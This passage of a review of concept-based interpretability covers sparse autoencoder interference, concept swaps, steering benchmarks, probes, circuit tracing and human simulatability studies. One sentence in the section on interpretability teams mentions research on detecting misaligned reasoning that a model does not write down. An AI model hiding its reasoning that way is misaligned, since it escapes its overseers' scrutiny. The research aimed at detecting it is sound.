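overlap × frequency of appearing together × average product of their coefficients when they do.

The overlap between two concepts is the cosine similarity of their directions. If the overlap is 0.5, a pair that appears together in 40% of inputs with an average product of 1 has an effective interference of 0.2, and so does a pair that appears together in 1% of inputs with an average product of 40. Removing one concept would usually cause a small ambiguity in the first pair and a rare but large one in the second, so the three factors are more informative than their product.

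Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 concepts, 40 of them active at a time, on the language model Pythia-160M. Overlap across the whole dictionary increased during training, while effective interference fell from an early peak. This fits their mathematical analysis, which predicts that training separates the directions of concepts that are active together more than those of other concepts. Cosine similarities would therefore be a poor guide to which removals are ambiguous.

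In trained autoencoders with separate encoder and decoder weights, the usual design, interference between concepts still amounted to about 40% to 50% of the squared length of the rebuilt activations, summing the absolute values of the interactions. Much of the activation therefore cannot be assigned to a single concept. The encoder had learned to exclude most of this overlap when computing coefficients, so the coefficients could indicate that a removed concept was absent even though the activation still had a component in that concept's direction.

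Costa and Tolooshams caution that effective interference does not measure causal relevance or effects on behaviour. For example, the wheel and tyre directions overlap only in the first channel. If the head used only the second channel, removing "wheel" by either method would not change the output, however large the interference.

### Changing the concepts in a deepfake detector

In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) used swaps to study an image classifier that distinguishes real faces from manipulated ones. They extracted 16 concepts from a late layer and gave them names such as "fake mouth" and "real nose". Their method learns two directions for each concept, one for detecting it and one for the change it makes to the activations. Learning both directions lets the method describe cases like the dog classifier, where the pattern in the activations is (1, 1) but the head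 uses only (1, 0).

In one experiment, researchers split each image's activations into a base, at which every concept is exactly at its detection threshold, and the concepts' contributions. They then combined the base of one image with the concept coefficients of another. In 87.34% of cases, the classifier gave the combination the same label as the image that supplied the coefficients.

The baseline for this figure may be well above 50%. About 78% of the test images are fake. If the researchers paired images at random and the classifier was accurate, both images would have the same label about 66% of the time, and a swap that did nothing would appear to succeed in all those cases. The experiment also swapped all 16 concepts at once, so it supports the claim that together they contain much of what the classifier uses, but it does not test whether the classifier uses the "fake mouth" concept.

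In another experiment, Vanian and colleagues tried to correct the classifier's mistakes by adding or removing selected concepts, and succeeded 99.8% of the time. This shows that changing the concept directions is enough to change the label, but not that they caused the mistakes, because the procedure selected concepts with a strong influence and set them to unusually high or low values. In a more detailed test on 20 images, ten of them misclassified, they changed concepts one after another, and the average scores moved as intended.

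One concept had a sensitivity score of 0.98 for "real", among the highest, even though the method did not detect it in any training or test image. Like the dormant value in the toy network, this concept could change the output but did not seem to be part of how the classifier normally worked.

The study reports no comparison with random directions. Swapping 16 random directions that account for as much of the activations' variance would show how much of the 87% depends on these particular concepts. This control matters because partly random dictionaries can also do well on interventions, as Korznikov and colleagues found when editing facts in a language model.

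### Steering language models

Steering means adding a concept's direction to a language model's activations while it writes. For example, adding a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction should make the model mention the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether directions from sparse autoencoders steer better than simpler methods, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

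The concepts came from descriptions of the autoencoders' directions. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that expressed it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. The competing methods learned from these 144 examples. The simplest, difference-in-means, takes the average activation for the responses that express the concept, subtracts the average for the ordinary ones, and uses the result as the direction. The autoencoder didn't need these examples because it already had a direction with a matching description.

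Wu and colleagues then steered the model while it answered ordinary requests. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for responding to the request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which drops sharply if any one of them is low. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 points gets zero. This matters because strong enough steering can make a model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly, which expresses the concept without answering the request. Wu and colleagues chose the strength of each intervention using half of the requests and scored it on the other half.

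Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means, even though the concepts came from descriptions of the autoencoders' own features. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, did best among the methods that change activations. It learns one direction for both detecting and steering a concept.

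A direction can get a poor steering score because its description is wrong, even if adding it changes the model's output. People or language models usually describe a concept by looking at texts in which it is active. Such a description covers what activates the concept, which may differ from the effect of adding it. For example, a direction that is active on the word "not" may make the model contradict the user when it is added.

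The choice of direction seems to explain part of the result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and relabel autoencoder concepts, and came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. The dictionaries therefore contained much better steering directions than the original descriptions had identified. But their method needs labels, and doing without labels is one of the main advantages of sparse autoencoders. They also found that, contrary to earlier work, concepts did not have to be very sparse to steer well.

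In a preliminary report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner say that a concept's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. The dog example would suggest the same, since the collar channel is easy to recognise in the activations but has no connection to the score.

Steering with autoencoders has sometimes worked. Wu and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who used autoencoder concepts to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for matching text) in its code. None of the other methods they tested gave better control without reducing the model's abilities more.

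### Detecting a concept with a probe

Researchers have also compared autoencoder concepts with ordinary probes at detecting properties of a text. This tests whether the dictionary makes information easier to find, but it cannot show what the model uses because it does not intervene on the model. A probe trained on all the activations can use at least as much information as one trained on the autoencoder's coefficients, because the autoencoder computes the coefficients from those activations. The dictionary can still help when labelled examples are scarce, if one of its concepts already matches the property.

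In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoder concepts improve probes on more than 100 datasets. They chose conditions in which ready-made concepts ought to help: few examples, classes of unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on autoencoder concepts sometimes outperformed ordinary probes on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve the results.

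Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe still worked on kinds of requests absent from its training data, while probes that used concepts from sparse autoencoders did worse on them. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

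In AxBench, difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and sparse autoencoders were again not competitive. Some of the test texts used a related word in a different sense, so a concept that responds to a word regardless of its meaning would do badly on them.

All these comparisons start with a property that someone has already named, so a researcher can collect examples and find a direction directly, as TCAV does. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue for a different role in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. An autoencoder can suggest a property that nobody thought to look for, such as a watermark in photographs of horses. Researchers can then collect examples with and without the watermark and test its effect by simpler means. Autoencoders may still be useful for this even if they do worse than probes on known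 concepts, although failing to find important concepts would count against them.

### Tracing circuits through learned concepts

The most detailed successes come from following several concepts through a model. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with transcoders. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. Its concepts therefore describe a step of the model's computation, not just the state of one layer.

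The method calculates how strongly one concept contributes to a later one. If the earlier concept has the coefficient u and adds the direction d to the residual stream, and the later concept's encoder has the weights e, the direct contribution is

u(d · e).

If u = 2 and d · e = 0.5, the earlier concept adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the sum that determines whether the later concept is active. Calculating this for every pair gives a graph of how the concepts lead to an answer on a particular input. The researchers hold the attention patterns fixed to keep the calculation linear, so the graph does not explain why an attention head moved information from one word to another.

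The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers tested it by intervening on that model. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When they replaced the "Texas" concepts with "California" concepts from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than removing "Texas" and finding that the answer changes, because the hypothesis predicted the new answer.

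However, the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among these successes. The graphs also contain error terms for whatever the transcoder did not reproduce. Researchers can check the method on cases where they already know the mechanism, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does.

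### What interpretability teams say now

The two best-known industrial teams have moved away from trying to break models down completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a change from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on specific safety problems with measurable results, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Smith and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main goal had been to decompose networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact. In the year before the update, it gave more weight to research likely to help with safety within 18 months, including detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

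This is a change in priorities, not an announcement that dictionary learning has failed. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate real incidents. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) call sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and present a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation.

Cammarata, who helped describe the neuron for cat faces and car fronts in 2020, now doubts that networks need a separate dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he attributes InceptionV1's mixed neurons mostly to problems with its architecture and the tools used to study it. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. If this holds for other networks, researchers could intervene on neurons directly and avoid the ambiguity of overlapping directions. He presents his view as a working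 hypothesis. Researchers would still need to run the same tests of whether the network uses a neuron, even one that is easy to interpret.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens also finds concepts from their effects on later computation. It averages the derivatives of later values with respect to a layer's activations. The October *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. This version groups similar activations, fits a separate set of derivatives to each group and gives little weight to the groups that produce poor results. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

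Derivatives and dictionaries tend to make opposite mistakes. The dog classifier's derivative is (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the collar that the dictionary's direction (1, 1) includes. The toy network's derivative is (0, 2, 1), which gives the most weight to the value that is always zero.

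## Do concept explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Researchers have also tested concept explanations on people. If someone studies explanations of a model and can then predict its answers to new inputs, the explanations have taught them something about the model. Researchers call this simulatability.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) introduced a benchmark for how well explanations help people predict an image classifier's answers. A participant studies five photographs, each with the model's answer and an explanation, then predicts the model's answers for seven new photographs. Each participant does this three times. The new photographs come without explanations because an explanation can reveal the answer. For example, if a heatmap were red for one label and blue for the other, people could predict every answer without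 learning how the model works.

The utility score is the participants' average accuracy divided by that of people who had no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. A control group gets maps of whatever stands out in each picture, computed without the model, to check whether any extra picture would improve predictions just by making people pay more attention.

### CRAFT on three tasks

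The benchmark has three tasks, each with a different model. The first model distinguishes huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorts leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third is a standard ResNet50, and participants predict whether it will label a photograph "kit fox" or "red fox", two species it often confuses.

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT and ACE on new participants, with 22 to 32 people for each method and task. They reused the earlier study's results for heatmaps and for people who saw no explanations. The table shows average accuracy, with the utility score in brackets.

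| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Best heatmap method | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT with concept attribution maps | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

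On huskies and wolves, people mispredicted the model's output about 6% of the time with CRAFT, compared with about 18% with Grad-CAM, the best heatmap method on that task. Much of CRAFT's advantage came from its concept attribution maps, since CRAFT without them did only slightly better than Grad-CAM.

On leaves, CRAFT beats the best heatmaps by about one percentage point. With around 30 people making 21 predictions each, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The result supports the claim that CRAFT helps with this task, but not that it helps more than a heatmap.

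Some of the researchers who developed CRAFT also developed the benchmark, and the comparison used groups recruited for separate studies. It would be more convincing if another team repeated it with all the conditions in a single study.

### Why the foxes were harder

None of the methods improved people's predictions on the fox task. Colin and colleagues had already found this for heatmaps. They suggested that a heatmap may show that the network relied on the ears, but not whether it responded to their shape, size or colour. This matters little when the important regions look different, as snow and grass do, but the ears of two foxes look much alike. Across the three tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the regions they highlighted for the two labels looked more similar.

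People given CRAFT's concepts were right only 52% of the time, even though concepts are meant to supply this missing information. Either the missing information was not the main problem, or the crops did not supply it. Crops of a kit fox's ear and a red fox's ear may be as hard to compare as two heatmaps.

Another possible reason is that CRAFT's crops taught people to recognise the species instead of the model's mistakes. The researchers chose these species because ResNet50 often confuses them, and they made sure that half of its answers were wrong, so someone who learned to tell the foxes apart perfectly would predict the model correctly only 50% of the time. Comparing the participants' answers with the true species would test this explanation.

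The husky classifier also followed a rule that people could learn from 15 examples. ResNet50's confusion of the foxes may not follow such a simple rule, in which case even a faithful explanation might be too complicated to learn in a few minutes.

### What correct predictions are evidence of

The husky task also had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so people who judged by the animal would have been correct only half the time. Participants who used CRAFT were correct 94.5% of the time, which is good evidence that it drew their attention to something that varies with the model's answers.

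This is only indirect evidence that the model uses the concepts. In the earlier example where every dog wears a collar, someone who learned "collar means dog" would predict the classifier's output perfectly, even though the classifier uses only the ears. Prediction tests are therefore more informative when they separate things that usually occur together, as the husky task did for animals and backgrounds.

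Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 participants to identify which attributes were relevant to a model. They used artificially generated images so that they could control which attributes were relevant. Participants who compared images and the model's predictions did better than those who had concept-based explanations. The study came before CRAFT, so it does not contradict CRAFT's results, but it shows that concepts can be less helpful than well-chosen examples.

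An explanation can be faithful and still have a poor utility score. A complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict an answer. Colin and colleagues found that heatmap methods with good deletion scores were not generally more useful to people, and some of the best on deletion were among the least useful. They compared only six methods, but the result is a reason not to treat a deletion score as a measure of usefulness.

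### Do the crops belong together?

Fel and colleagues used different tests to find out whether splitting a concept at an earlier layer makes it easier to understand. The participants were 36 people who work in machine learning, recruited through the researchers' laboratory and company, and 37 laypeople.

In one test, participants looked at five crops from the same class and tried to pick the one that came from a different concept. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

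| | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, original concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Odd one out, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Preferred the sub-concept for a given crop | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The improvement was not statistically significant for experts (p = 0.18). It was significant for laypeople (p = 0.043), but would not be after a standard correction for testing two groups. The evidence that sub-concepts are more coherent is therefore weak.

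The preference for sub-concepts was much clearer (p < 0.001 in both participant groups). Participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which set of crops it matched better. But a smaller set of similar pictures will often seem a better match however it was formed, so sorting the parent concept's crops by colour might produce the same preference. Including such sets in the test would show whether the network's earlier layer adds anything.

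Both tests, like the earlier tests of ACE's concepts, measure how coherent a group of pictures is, not whether the model uses the concept. The same is true of the survey in *FaCT* (2025), in which 38 people judged how interpretable concepts looked, with and without heatmaps marking the relevant parts of each picture.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) gives each concept separate scores for these two properties. One score is the cosine similarity between the concept's direction and the activations of image segments that show the concept. The other is the similarity between the direction and the gradient of the label's score. In the earlier example of a bicycle on a lawn, the "grass" direction would score 1 for matching images of grass and 0 for affecting the label.

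Tests of how well people understand concepts may also favour some kinds of concept over others. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured how well people understood features from six large vision models. Models whose heatmaps were easier to compress, roughly those whose features covered a few compact regions, scored higher on agreement. The other two measures of interpretability showed the same tendency, but not significantly. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts would probably do badly on such tests because they are active almost everywhere except on the animal. Yet they are among the most important concepts for labels such as "rabbit".

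### Head or fur?

A concept is plausible if people expect the model to use it, and faithful if the model does use it. *FACE* illustrates how the two can differ with a ResNet-34 that recognises rabbits. CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept for "rabbit", while FACE, which also fits the network's predictions, ranked the fur on the body highest. The FACE paper argues that it is a mistake to assume that a network relies on the same features as people, who might find "head" more natural.

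That argument is right, but it does not show that "fur" is the faithful answer. FACE's evidence is that its concepts do better on deletion and insertion tests, but those tests depend on the dictionary as well as the network. The head and the fur are also each the most important concept only within their own dictionary, so the network could use both.

A prediction test could help decide between the two explanations. People would study one of them, then predict the network's answers for rabbits with their heads hidden and for rabbits with only their heads visible. If the network relies mainly on fur, people who studied the "fur" explanation should predict more accurately. Unlike asking people which concept they prefer, this test could favour the explanation that seems less plausible.

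### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how well people cope with longer lists of concepts. Each explanation was a weighted sum of labelled concepts. For "bedroom", a bed might add 4.2 to the score and a coffee table subtract 1.5. Participants marked which concepts they saw in a photograph, and a program calculated scores for four possible scenes. The researchers counted the highest-scoring scene as the participant's prediction. Another group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts. The study had 125 participants.

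| | Concepts recognised | Median seconds per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation would give the model's answer if someone marked every concept correctly. More than a third of the predictions were still wrong, and these errors therefore came from people failing to recognise concepts.

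Concepts gave little or no advantage over examples, though results varied so much between participants that the study can't rule out a moderate one. Anyone proposing a concept explanation should still compare it with a set of examples, which takes less time to use.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of what participants preferred. Given a choice of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. CRAFT uses 25 concepts per class, which is within this limit.

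The concepts in such explanations also depend on the probe dataset, the labelled images that researchers use to build the explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. The two datasets also gave very different TCAV directions for the same concept, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08 across 32 concepts, although both sets of directions detected their concepts reasonably well.

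They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. CRAFT needs no labelled concepts, but its dictionary also depends on which photographs the user chooses.

Some labelled concepts are also harder to recognise than the scene they are supposed to explain. For "bathroom", one method's top concepts were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Each was harder for a linear classifier to detect from a network's activations than "bathroom" was for the scene classifier. If the network identified bathrooms by first recognising toilets and showers, we would expect those to be easier to detect than the scene. The scene classifier may be responding to something else that bathrooms share, such as tiles, and the listed concepts may only occur alongside it.

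People may also use explanations for purposes other than predicting what a model will do. In Furby (2025), *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, people work with concept bottleneck models, and some can correct the concepts the model detects. Some groups of laypeople use an accurate model and others use an inaccurate one. This comparison is useful because, if the model were nearly always right, an explanation could seem helpful merely by making people trust the model more.

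### Language models in place of people

Because studies with people are expensive, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the participants with language models. The simulator, a language model such as GPT-4o-mini, reads a description of a classification task, usually with examples of the classifier's answers and an explanation. The explanation lists the important concepts, usually with the words that activate each one most. The simulator then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts without seeing explanations of them. Testing 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, method and other settings cost about seven dollars.

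NMF ranked first overall, followed by sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, another factorisation method. Explanations based on single neurons came next, ahead of no explanation. PCA and its close relative SVD came last, so their explanations were worse than none. Since PCA reconstructs activations well, this is further evidence that good reconstruction does not make concepts useful.

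Explanations made no significant difference when the simulator, a language model, was given the real label names. A language model can usually classify a biography as "surgeon" without an explanation, and the classifier often gives the same answer. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. They acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank the explanation methods in the same order as the language model did.

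A follow-up study, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), found problems with both versions of the test. It used texts of which the classifier mislabelled half, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet simulators that were given only the task and the label names scored over 70% on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, perhaps because the same texts are hard for both models. This means a simulator can score well without any information about the particular classifier.

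Explanations raised these scores slightly for three of the four simulators, but their content often seemed to matter little. For the label "dentist", a sparse autoencoder produced a concept with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD's concept had words such as "scholarship" and "professor". Yet both methods averaged 0.712 on the set of occupations that included dentists. Explanations helped most with labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

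Hiding the label names creates a different problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. The follow-up study added a method whose "concepts" were only the label names, so the explanation for Class_0 might be "surgeon". This method beat every real one, although it reveals nothing about how the classifier works. NMF's first place in the original study may therefore partly reflect how well its words reveal the hidden labels.

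Poché and colleagues recommend that future tests include this baseline, more of the classifier's errors, and tasks that the simulator can't easily solve by itself. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so larger models may make better use of explanations.

### Checking names that a language model wrote

Large dictionaries have too many concepts for people to name, so language models often write the names. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) reports that the most common human evaluation is to show people the inputs that most strongly activate a concept and ask whether the name fits. It also notes that human evaluation is less common in mechanistic interpretability than in related areas of language research.

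*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this check doesn't test whether the name fits weaker activations, or whether the concept is active on everything the name covers. Chanin and colleagues' concept for words starting with S would probably pass, because people wouldn't see that it is inactive on "short". *Beyond Top Activations* measures the correlation between the name and the concept's activity across all inputs, which would count "short" as an error.

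A concept's name may fit every input that activates the concept but not match its effect on the output, as the steering experiments suggested. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests names against that effect. Three graduate students read the names of 100 concepts from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B and chose which of three sets of texts matched each name. One of the sets reflected the concept's effect on the model's output. The study used their choices to check whether a language model could replace human judges, and the language model agreed with the students often enough to pass a statistical test for replacing them. Matching a name to the correct set is better evidence about what a concept does in the model than finding that the name fits the inputs that activate the concept most.
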